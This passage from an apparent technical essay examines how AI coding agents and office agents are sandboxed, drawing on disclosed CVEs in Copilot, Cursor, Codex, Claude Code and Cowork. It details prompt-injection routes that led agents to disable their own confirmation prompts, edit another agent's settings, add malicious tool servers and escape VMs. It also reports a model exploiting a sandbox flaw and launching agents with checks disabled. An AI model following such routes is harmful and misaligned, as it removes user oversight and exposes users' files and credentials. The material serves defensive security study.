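Copilot's agent mode runs in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which acts as the harness. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced on August 25, explains that the editor ran some tools automatically, such as the one for reading files. The editor asked the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as installing an extension, and any use of a tool from an outside MCP server. GitHub describes these confirmations as the primary defence against prompt injection.

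File edits had a weaker check. VS Code saved each edit to disk before showing the user buttons to keep or undo it, so the "keep" button did nothing. GitHub designed it this way because an agent changes several files step by step. This is reasonable for source code, which usually has no effect until somebody builds or runs it, but VS Code reloads a settings file after every change.

Suppose the maintainer in the bug-fixing example uses Copilot, and the stranger's report describes a crash but also includes a request to change the project's settings. If the model complies, it can edit the settings file without approval because the file is in the project folder. VS Code then reloads the file and no longer requires the maintainer to confirm anything. From then on, the stranger's text can lead the model to run any command the maintainer could run.

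Running commands is a higher privilege than editing project files. A command can read passwords, delete files elsewhere or install software, and an undo button can't reverse that, whereas the damage from an edit stays in one folder and the maintainer can usually undo it. The only barrier between the two privileges was a confirmation prompt, which Copilot could remove by editing a file. Copilot could therefore change its own access rules, like O'Hara in Saltzer and Schroeder's example.

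Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a setting that turned off every confirmation, including those for web browsing. The setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it on Windows, macOS and Linux. Rehberger put instructions in a source file that got Copilot to open the calculator, a common harmless way to show that code has run. In another demonstration, the hijacked agent downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote control server. Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but was much less reliable, partly because models often refused them.

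Besides the approval setting, Copilot could write to files that defined tasks for the editor to run, to the list of tool servers, and to the settings of other agents in the same project.

### Discovery and repair

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on June 29, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzouk, another researcher, seems to have found it at about the same time. In a security assessment, GitHub found the same underlying problem through a different file. In that case, Copilot changed how VS Code launched a tool server, and the calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit.

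The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), published on August 12, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The score is based on high possible damage from an attack that happens on the user's own machine and needs some action by the user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment the next day that lists no known exploitation. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, in releases of version 17.14 before 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product, so a VS Code user who relied on the record alone could have missed the danger.

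Rehberger considered the flaw fixed by Microsoft's August security updates. According to GitHub, by August 25 VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the workspace, and a test version asked for confirmation before the agent changed configuration files. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on September 11, extended that confirmation to all users. By default it covers common system folders, files outside the workspace and dotfiles, whose names start with a dot and which often hold settings.

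The same release renamed the setting that turns off all confirmations and did not carry over old values, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again and get past a warning. Microsoft did this because it had seen users enable the setting without thinking through the consequences. The change would also have disabled any value that an attacker had planted under the old name.

### Adding tools in Cursor

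Cursor, another AI code editor, had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54135. Its agent could write to the file that listed the MCP servers whose tools it could use. Each entry includes the command that starts the server, so a new entry could give the agent more tools and run a program on the user's computer. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) attributes the flaw to Cursor's approval rule, which let the agent create a dotfile without approval, though not edit an existing one. Projects that didn't already have the file were therefore exposed. The record lists a severity score of 8.6 and a fix in version 1.3.9.

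The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw. In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, its researcher Abu (2025) showed that an attacker could exploit it by posting a message in a public Slack channel, if the user had connected Cursor to Slack and the agent read the message. Cursor started any newly listed server without asking. As in VS Code, it saved suggested edits before the user had accepted or rejected them, so the command ran even if the user rejected the edit. Aim Labs reported the flaw on July 7, 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day.

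The write in Copilot removed a check, while the Cursor attack left the permission settings unchanged and added a program that the harness would trust. A rule that protected only the permission settings would not have prevented the Cursor attack. Cursor's settings files had the same problem as Copilot's. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same gap between creating and editing these files, which Cursor also closed in version 1.3.9.

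Problems with AI code editors continued after the repair. Cursor's protection for sensitive files treated capital and lowercase letters as different, but many computers treat them as the same, so the agent could reach a protected file under a name that the check did not recognise. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) lists version 1.7 as the fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported that by the end of the year Marzouk had collected more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions, including Copilot and Cursor, and that 24 of them had CVE numbers. The collection covers several kinds of attack that combine prompt injection with an editor's legitimate features.

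### Agents that change each other's settings

Many developers run two coding agents on one project, for instance to have one check the other's work. Each agent keeps its settings and instructions in its own files, often in the shared project folder. After the summer's disclosures, some companies stopped an agent from changing its own settings without permission, but the agent could still write to most other files.

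In September 2025, Rehberger showed that one coding agent could still change another's settings. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a prompt injection made Copilot add a tool server to the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the developer next used Claude Code, it loaded the changed configuration and ran the attacker's code. Rehberger pointed out that Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings. Microsoft did not consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate security update, though its team might improve the protections. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, concluded that locking an agent's own settings no longer works as a defence once several agents share an environment.

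*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) reports the same result, which Kaplan reached before learning of Rehberger's demonstration. Kaplan tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Linux. At the time, Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default, but it often asked for permission and was cautious about changing certain files. Codex ran in a sandbox where the project folder was writable and Codex's configuration directory was read-only or inaccessible, and it usually wrote to project files without asking.

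When Kaplan asked either agent to weaken its own settings, it generally refused or its sandbox blocked the change, but each agent was willing to weaken the other's settings. Codex could do this from inside its sandbox, which treated Claude Code's settings as an ordinary project file. The change took effect when the developer next launched the other agent, which read the file at start-up and ran with fewer restrictions.

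Both agents tended to refuse when they could see the whole plan at once, though Kaplan gives no success rates. These refusals came from the models' own judgement of a request, which an attacker can try to get around by presenting the request differently. Two minor versions earlier, Codex would still rewrite its own settings, which Kaplan reported to OpenAI.

Kaplan calls each agent a confused deputy because it does not recognise that the file it is writing controls what another agent may do. The other agent may already have wider access.

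### How MITRE classifies the pattern

The research organisation MITRE lists this pattern in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration. The definition, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings. It also covers turning off controls that require a person to approve harmful actions, as happened in Copilot. According to the definition, such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

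ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's purpose. PromptRiskDB, a database that copies ATLAS entries, lists AML.T0081 under persistence (keeping a foothold over time) and defence evasion. Rehberger and Kaplan call the technique privilege escalation. Both descriptions fit the Copilot case, where one edit disabled a defence and so gave the agent a right it had lacked.

This kind of flaw can also occur without the model making the change. MITRE (2026) investigated a flaw in the AI agent OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, in which a malicious web page could change the agent's configuration after the user clicked a link. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host outside the sandbox. Blocking the model from changing the agent's settings would not have been enough to prevent this, because the change came from a web page.

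### Approval, location and write protection

The smallest fix is to ask the user before saving a change to a sensitive file. The agent can then still adjust settings when there is a good reason. This safeguard depends on the user reading the prompt, which people do less carefully after approving many of them. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the editor still saves most edits before the user reviews them. The editor's confirmation prompt for sensitive files covers supported editing tools, but a terminal command can change the same file without triggering it, and a user who has chosen to allow all actions may see no prompt.

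The harness also needs a correct list of sensitive files or settings. Cursor's developers missed newly created files and then differences in capitalisation. OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model must not change, but its developers added new settings without extending the list. CraftedSignal (2026) reports that version 2026.4.23 replaced this list with one of settings the model may change, and that it refuses changes to any others. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

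Developers can also store permission settings outside the project. The editor Zed once let a project's settings file turn off confirmation for tool calls. Feldman and Kleingeld, in *Ignore project-local settings*, changed Zed to read that setting only from the user's global settings. They were concerned that an attacker could add a settings file to a shared project and persuade the user to switch to that version. The attack doesn't require an agent to edit anything, so asking before each edit would not prevent it.

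Keeping a settings file outside the project does not protect it if the agent can still write to it. In GitHub's test, Copilot changed a settings file in the user's home directory, and Abu's account of the Cursor flaw also concerns a file there. Zed therefore adds a check on edits to its settings folders. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, these edits prompt the user or fail, even if the user has approved all tools by default.

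Organisations can also set rules that users and projects cannot override. Claude Code reads such rules from system directories, which an ordinary account usually cannot change, and Codex has a similar mechanism. Kaplan warns that administrators have to configure these rules correctly for every agent in use, and that neither product came with restrictive rules.

Enforced write protection does not depend on the user's attention, but it works only on the programs it covers. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the editor's sandbox restricts terminal commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file tools. The attack described in CVE-2025-53773 changed the settings through file editing, so this kind of sandbox would have limited the commands that followed but would not have stopped the change itself. The sandbox is also off by default, according to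 VS Code's *AI settings reference*.

Write protection works best when all trusted settings are stored outside the project. A sandbox can then leave the whole project writable and refuse writes everywhere else. If some settings stay inside, the sandbox has to block writes to each one separately, including the settings of other agents. In Kaplan's test, the Codex sandbox protected Codex's own configuration but not Claude Code's.

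## OpenAI Codex and read-only settings inside a writable project

Codex keeps some of its settings in a folder named .codex inside the project, beside the source code that the agent is supposed to edit. The version-control system Git also keeps its data in the project, in a folder named .git. By default, the agent can write to the project but not to these two folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists .agents as a third protected folder and includes everything inside all three in the protection.

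Git's folder needs protection because it can contain hooks, commands that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. If the bug-fixing assistant could write a hook, the maintainer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox with the maintainer's full rights. In some projects .git is a small file that gives the location of the real folder, so Codex protects both the file and the folder.

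According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex keeps the settings read-only by having the operating system restrict each command, and every program the command starts inherits the restrictions. The harness couldn't enforce this by reading commands in advance, because a command may start a test runner, which starts other programs, and any of them could write to a file. Unlike the restrictions in VS Code's sandbox, Codex's also apply to the agent's built-in file operations.

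### Three layers of mounts on Linux

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a program that starts another program with its own view of the file system. It builds this view from mounts. A mount attaches a folder at some location with its own access rights, and a later mount can cover part of an earlier one. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the guide to this part of Codex's source code, gives the order:

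1. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file system read-only, so at this point the command could not write anywhere.
2. It mounts each writable folder on top, this time with the right to write. These are normally the project folder and temporary folders such as /tmp.
3. It mounts the protected folders inside them read-only again.

The kernel allows a write to a source file, which reaches the second layer, but refuses a write to .codex, which reaches the third. Codex also separates the command from the host's other processes, stops it from gaining rights by launching a more privileged program, and blocks network access with seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's requests to the kernel.

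The harness also has to choose the right copy of bubblewrap. Linux finds programs by searching a list of folders, and a project could contain a program with the same name. Codex ignores any copy in the current working folder, so the agent can't replace the program that restricts it by saving a file there. If the computer has no other copy, Codex uses a bundled one and warns the user.

### Why Landlock was not enough

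Until early 2026, Codex used a different mechanism on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, which Willison (2025) published in November, describes Codex using seccomp to restrict network access and Landlock to restrict file access. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own rights. The program can add restrictions later but never remove them, and its child processes inherit them.

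Landlock can confine an agent to a project, but it can't make a folder read-only inside a writable project. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation of the feature, each rule grants rights to a folder and everything below it. A set of rules permits an access if at least one rule along the file's path grants it. If one rule makes the project writable and another makes .git readable, both apply to files in .git, and the project's rule permits writing to them. The .git rule can't prevent this, because Landlock rules can only grant rights, not remove them.

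The harness could instead grant write access to each of the project's other folders separately. But the agent could not then create a new file at the top level of the project, because that requires a right over the project folder, and .git would inherit that right.

Suess (2026) proposed a fix in *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, a set of kernel changes that would let a rule ignore rights granted on parent folders. It would also stop a restricted program from renaming or moving the protected folder. Otherwise the program could move the folder before exiting, and the next sandbox would apply its rules to the wrong place. The eighth version is from May 2026, and the kernel's documentation from October still doesn't include the option.

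Codex's protection of these folders therefore reached Linux late. When OpenAI added .codex to the protected folders, the rule worked only on macOS, like the existing rule for .git. The developers later had Codex mount the folders read-only on Linux before applying Landlock, but OpenAI (2026) withdrew that step on January 15, which left only Landlock again. Codex switched to Bubblewrap on Linux in version 0.115. The delay may explain why Kaplan, testing a slightly older version on Linux, found that Codex would still rewrite its own settings. Codex can still fall back on Landlock, but only for rules that don't need exceptions inside a writable folder.

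### Protected folders that do not exist yet

Many projects have no .codex folder, and bubblewrap can't make a missing folder read-only. Without another rule, the agent could create the folder and add settings, which Codex might load in a later session. Cursor had this kind of gap, and Claude Code has had a flaw involving a missing settings file.

When part of a protected path does not exist, Codex has Bubblewrap mount /dev/null at the first missing part. /dev/null is a special file that is always empty and discards whatever programs write to it. Because a file occupies the name, no command in the sandbox can create a folder there. Codex does the same when part of the path is a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another location, because the agent might otherwise change where the link leads.

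OpenAI's general documentation describes .codex and .agents as protected when they exist as folders. The stronger rule appears only in the guide to the Linux sandbox, so it may not apply on other systems.

### macOS and Windows

macOS comes with a suitable mechanism, Seatbelt. Codex starts each command with a Seatbelt policy that it generates for the purpose, and the policy can make a folder read-only inside a writable one. OpenAI's developers test this by running commands that try to change Codex's settings and add a Git hook, and checking that both attempts fail.

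Windows had no equivalent. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, describes the alternatives in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. One was to run the agent at low integrity and relabel the project as low-integrity, so that the "no write up" rule would protect everything else. Wiesen's team rejected this because every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written to the project.

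The team instead created an artificial identity for the sandbox. Windows allows a write only if both this identity and the account running the command have permission. Codex gives the identity write access to the project but explicitly denies it access to .git, .codex and .agents. In the first version, commands ran under the user's own account, and Codex blocked the network mainly by giving programs false connection settings, which they could ignore. The current version runs commands under separate accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks network access for one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

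### Which rule applies to a write

Users can add their own exceptions. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a feature still in beta, defines three kinds of access. *Read* allows reading only, *write* allows reading and changing, and *deny* allows neither. When rules overlap, the one for the more specific path takes priority. If two rules name the same path, *deny* overrides *write*, and *write* overrides *read*.

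Suppose the maintainer makes the project writable, sets its *docs* folder to read-only and denies a file named .env, which holds passwords. Codex's standard protection for .codex stays in place. The bug-fixing assistant then runs commands that try to write to five files:

| File | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A source file | The project is writable | The write succeeds |
| A manual in *docs* | *docs* is read-only | The write fails, but the command can read the manual |
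| .env | The file is denied | The write fails, and so would an attempt to read the file |
| A settings file in .codex | .codex is read-only | The write fails, but the command can read the settings |
| A login script in the maintainer's home directory | No rule makes it writable | The write fails |

A rule for a more specific path can allow access to part of a denied folder. If the maintainer denied a folder named *private* but made its subfolder *drafts* writable, commands could write in *drafts* and nowhere else in *private*.

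A rule can also deny access to every file whose name matches a pattern, such as all .env files in the project. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, so the rule can miss one that appears while a command is running. Users can limit how many levels of folders Codex searches, and the rule won't cover files below that limit.

Restrictions on reading have been less reliable than restrictions on writing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its Codex users, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on a computer, no matter how Codex was configured.

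### Profiles and administrator settings

Codex groups these rules into named profiles. Three are built in: one allows only reading, one allows writing in the workspace, and one removes the sandbox. A user can write a new profile that extends either of the first two, but not the third, and lists only the differences. The new profile inherits the standard protections, including the read-only .codex folder, unless the user explicitly overrides them. OpenAI recommends this over starting from scratch, which may leave a protection out.

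A company may not want its employees to make these choices. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't override. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Administrators can also add rules for particular commands, but these rules can only forbid a command or make Codex ask for approval first.

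Administrators can also list the profiles that employees may use. Once they do, Codex refuses all others, including built-in profiles and any that OpenAI adds later. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a profile the administrator forgot about stays unavailable.

A company can keep its requirements for Codex in a system folder on each computer, distribute them through Apple's device management, or have Codex download them from OpenAI. Codex saves a signed copy of downloaded requirements for later use. If the download fails and Codex has no valid copy, it continues without them. A company that depends on downloaded requirements would do better to keep a copy in the system folder too, because Codex applies the local requirements to any setting the downloaded ones leave open.

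### CVE-2025-59532, a boundary that the model could choose

These controls are useful only if the harness gives the operating system the right boundary. In 2025, Codex sometimes took that boundary from the model. When the model requests a command, it can also specify the working directory, the folder where the command should start. Miggo, a security company, traces the flaw to Codex using this value to determine both where the command ran and which folder the sandbox made writable.

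If the model specified a folder outside the project, the sandbox could allow writes there. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes the result as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission. The flaw affected the code editor extension and versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of the command-line program. The entry lists a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

The network block still applied, so a command that escaped the project could not send the maintainer's files over the internet. But it could alter a file that a program outside the sandbox would use later.

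According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.39.0 and version 0.4.12 of the editor extension. Codex now bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, and it converts that folder's path to a standard form before checking it. The model's choice of working directory no longer affects the boundary.

The customer in Hardy's account could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, whereas in Codex the value the model supplied also determined whether the write was permitted. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the operating system correctly enforced the limits the harness gave it.

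### What the sandbox leaves out

Codex's permission profiles cover only commands that run inside the sandbox on the user's computer. They don't cover tools from MCP servers, connections to other apps, or the features that let Codex operate a browser or the desktop. These all have separate controls, such as a company's list of permitted MCP servers.

Codex also lets some commands run outside the sandbox. A user can approve a command that the sandbox has blocked, and rules can approve certain commands in advance. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it lets its engineers' agents run common, harmless commands outside the sandbox without asking. It also has a second AI agent review requests to leave the sandbox, which spares engineers many interruptions. If the reviewer fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the command. But the reviewer is a language model that reads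 recent context, so it is not the kind of safeguard David C recommends for limiting the damage from a prompt injection.

The sandbox also can't control what happens to a file after the agent writes it. OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shell start-up files as sensitive, because other programs may later run them outside the sandbox. In 2026 the security firm Pillar Security reported further flaws in Codex. Project files that other programs trust, such as Claude Code's settings, stay writable until someone adds a rule to protect them.

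## Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Codex can run some commands outside its sandbox, so whatever approves those commands can override the sandbox. Anthropic has handled that power differently in two products. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work, such as organising files and drafting reports. It originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no program outside the VM could grant an exception. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, compares the two designs and describes several failures.

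### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could judge a command.

Users approved about 93% of the permission prompts. Anthropic says they gave each one less attention as the number of prompts grew, a problem called approval fatigue. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve most of what a coding agent asks to do. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which gets harder as commands grow longer and people run several agents at once.

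Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can run without a permission prompt. Like Codex's, it is built on bubblewrap and Seatbelt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

### The process outside the sandbox

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default read most of the computer but write only to the folder where Claude Code is working. Its network traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that allows only approved domains. These limits also apply to any programs the command starts. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and rely on the permission system, whereas Codex's sandbox covers both commands and file tools.

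Some legitimate commands can't work within these limits. When one fails, the model may request to rerun it without the sandbox, and the outer process applies the usual permission check to the request. The outer process is then in the position of Hardy's compiler, because it has all the user's rights and the request may come from a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get a command out of the sandbox.

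Users can turn this exception off. If the sandbox fails to start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Users can make it stop instead.

Anthropic has since built an auto mode, in which a model-based classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that auto mode became the default in mid-August 2026.

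### Could a well-trained model replace the boundary?

Models now resist prompt injection well enough to raise the question of whether separation is still necessary. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, also on a Gray Swan benchmark. The improvement is large, though the comparison is rough because the attacks may have differed between the two tests.

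If the 0.1% rate held outside the benchmark, an attacker who filed the same malicious bug report with a thousand projects could expect about one success. Repetition alone could explain the rise to 5–6%, since an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

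Resistance also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 hijacked the browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged.

A low attack success rate may also reflect which attacks the testers tried. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Heaton recounts that Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. The sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result shows that a new attack can succeed even when every attack in a fixed set has failed.

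Training a model to ignore instructions from third parties also doesn't protect against harmful instructions that come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a prompt to an employee, who gave it to Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt contained an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have done the same. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the destination would have prevented the theft even when Claude complied.

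The two kinds of resistance don't necessarily improve together. When Anthropic tested models without its additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

A capable model may also cross a boundary on its own. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Its internal monitoring also found the model working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with the checks disabled. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to complete the user's task.

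### Settings read before the user agreed

A model's training makes no difference if the harness acts on a file before the model reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code in Claude Code before the user consented to anything.

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, but it read the project's settings during start-up, before asking. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and Claude Code immediately ran a hook that an attacker had written into the project's settings file. In the other two flaws, the program also processed material from the folder before the user had answered.

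Write protection on the developer's computer would not have helped, because the attacker had changed the file before the developer downloaded it. Anthropic fixed each flaw by not reading or running project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. The user can now refuse before the settings take effect, but may still accept out of habit or without knowing what they do. Zed's fix for project settings does not depend on the user in this way.

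Project settings can also widen the sandbox by adding writable folders. Anthropic explains that Claude Code combines the lists of these folders from company, user and project settings. A sandboxed command that could edit those settings might therefore give later commands more permissions.

### CVE-2026-25725, a file protected only if it existed

Claude Code had a rule against edits to its settings files, but the rule had a gap on Linux. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) explains that the folder containing the project's settings was writable. Claude Code made one settings file in that folder read-only, but it protected another only if that file existed when the session began.

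If the file was missing, malicious code in the sandbox could create it and add hooks. The next time Claude Code started, it would run those hooks outside the sandbox with the host's privileges. As with Auto-GPT's start-up file, the attack took effect after a restart. Sandboxed commands can run without a prompt, so the user might not have noticed the new file.

The flaw affected Claude Code versions before 2.1.2 and concerned the bubblewrap sandbox, which the program uses on Linux and in Windows' built-in Linux environment. MITRE's record, published on February 6, 2026, rates its severity 7.7 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists 8.8 under version 3.1. CISA's assessment on the day of publication listed no known exploitation.

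A researcher using the name edbr reported the flaw through the disclosure platform HackerOne. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2, which reached most users through automatic updates. Codex closes the same gap by mounting a placeholder over a missing folder.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Many of Cowork's users aren't programmers, so Anthropic did not expect them to judge commands. It wanted a boundary that was always on and required no decisions from them.

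In the first design, the VM had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running processes. According to Anthropic, the only parts of the host it could access were the workspace folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. The agent loop ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user. An injection could still lead the model to damage the workspace, but it could not get a process outside the VM to run a command on the host, because the design had no outer process that could do this.

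Anthropic used six main isolation mechanisms. The VM's kernel enforced four, and the other two worked from outside the VM, so Anthropic expected those two to hold even if the agent gained superuser rights inside it.

Running Cowork's agent loop inside the VM turned out to be unreliable, because Cowork became unusable if the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host, so that Claude could still respond and help find the problem, but kept commands and model-written code in the VM. It also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, because they were hard to audit there and could break when the VM was updated, and some needed databases on the host.

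Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the VM still limits the files and network connections available to code the agent runs. That protection still applies to commands, but no longer to some other actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the app now reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly on the user's device, and its own permission system controls those actions. If that system misidentified a file's location, the agent could reach files that the first design had hidden from it. Anthropic's experience suggests this risk is real, since it found that established tools such as VM software held up while the components it had built around them failed.

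The newer design is still stricter than Claude Code's default in one respect. If the VM isn't running, Cowork reports that the workspace is unavailable rather than running commands on the host.

### What the agent may do with a folder

Cowork can connect a folder in one of three modes. Read-only lets the agent open files but not change them, read-write also lets it change and delete them, and read-write-no-delete lets it change files but not delete them. An accountant could connect last year's records as read-only, a folder of drafts as read-write, and a shared archive as read-write-no-delete. The agent could presumably still overwrite the contents of files in the archive.

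These modes work only if Cowork identifies the right file. Anthropic therefore advises resolving symbolic links before checking a path. A company can also restrict which folders its employees may connect.

The agent has less control over its own boundary here than the model had in the Codex flaw CVE-2025-59532. For example, only the user can attach a folder on a network drive, a rule Anthropic calls a security boundary. The limits also differ between tools. If the user attaches a folder on a removable drive in Windows, the app's file tools can reach it, but commands can't, because the VM does not mount the drive.

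File modes don't control where the agent sends what it reads. One flaw reported to Anthropic let a malicious file in the workspace get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because they checked only the destination, and Cowork needs access to Anthropic to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the VM that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as permitting everything the agent can do there.

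### The disputes of July 2026

Two security companies published ways to bypass Cowork's isolation in July 2026. In the first attack, the attacker started on the user's computer and gained control inside the VM. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security firm Armadin obtained superuser rights in the Windows version's VM and removed its network limits. The host service that managed the VM checked that requests came from Anthropic's software but relied on that software to stay within its own session.

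Armadin reported the attack on March 20. Anthropic replied four days later that the attack did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. Anthropic has a point, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files without involving Cowork. But the VM could still be a good place for the attacker to hide. Armadin warned that a company's endpoint security software can't monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic acknowledges this.

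The second attack, SharedRoot, started in the VM and reached the host, which the VM is meant to prevent. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Accomplish AI, the company behind the attack, got an agent to read and change files across a Mac, far outside the connected folder and without a permission prompt. Cowork had given the VM read and write access to the host's whole file system and relied on the VM's kernel to keep ordinary programs away from it. A flaw in that kernel gave the agent superuser rights, which let it reach everything the Mac's user could.

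Anthropic's reply to Armadin does not apply to this case, because the agent did not need a foothold on the host. Accomplish AI estimated that the problem exposed about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix.

TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* notes that Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. The fix does not change what Cowork shares with the VM, so another kernel flaw could have the same effect. Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the wider share read-only. A read-only share would have prevented changes to the user's files, but not stopped them from being read.

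### The move to the cloud

Cowork was already running new tasks in the cloud by default when Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot on July 23. Bonggolto (2026) had reported this on July 7 in *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work*. Running tasks in the cloud avoids the SharedRoot route, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, said users disliked that the local VM took up disk space, used battery power and reduced performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

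Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud design. The agent loop and the code it runs again share one sandbox, this time on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys it when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. The sandbox holds only temporary tokens for its session, and the credentials for connected services stay outside it.

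When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the cloud session sends a request to the Claude desktop app. The app gives access only to connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. Like the monitor in OpenSSH, the app holds rights that the exposed part of the system lacks, so the user's other files are safe only if the app's checks are correct.

The user gives up some privacy in return, because any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. Companies can turn cloud sessions off and keep using Cowork locally. But according to Anthropic, all new sessions on individual plans now run in the cloud, and only tasks that users started on their own computers before October 6, 2026 stay on those computers.

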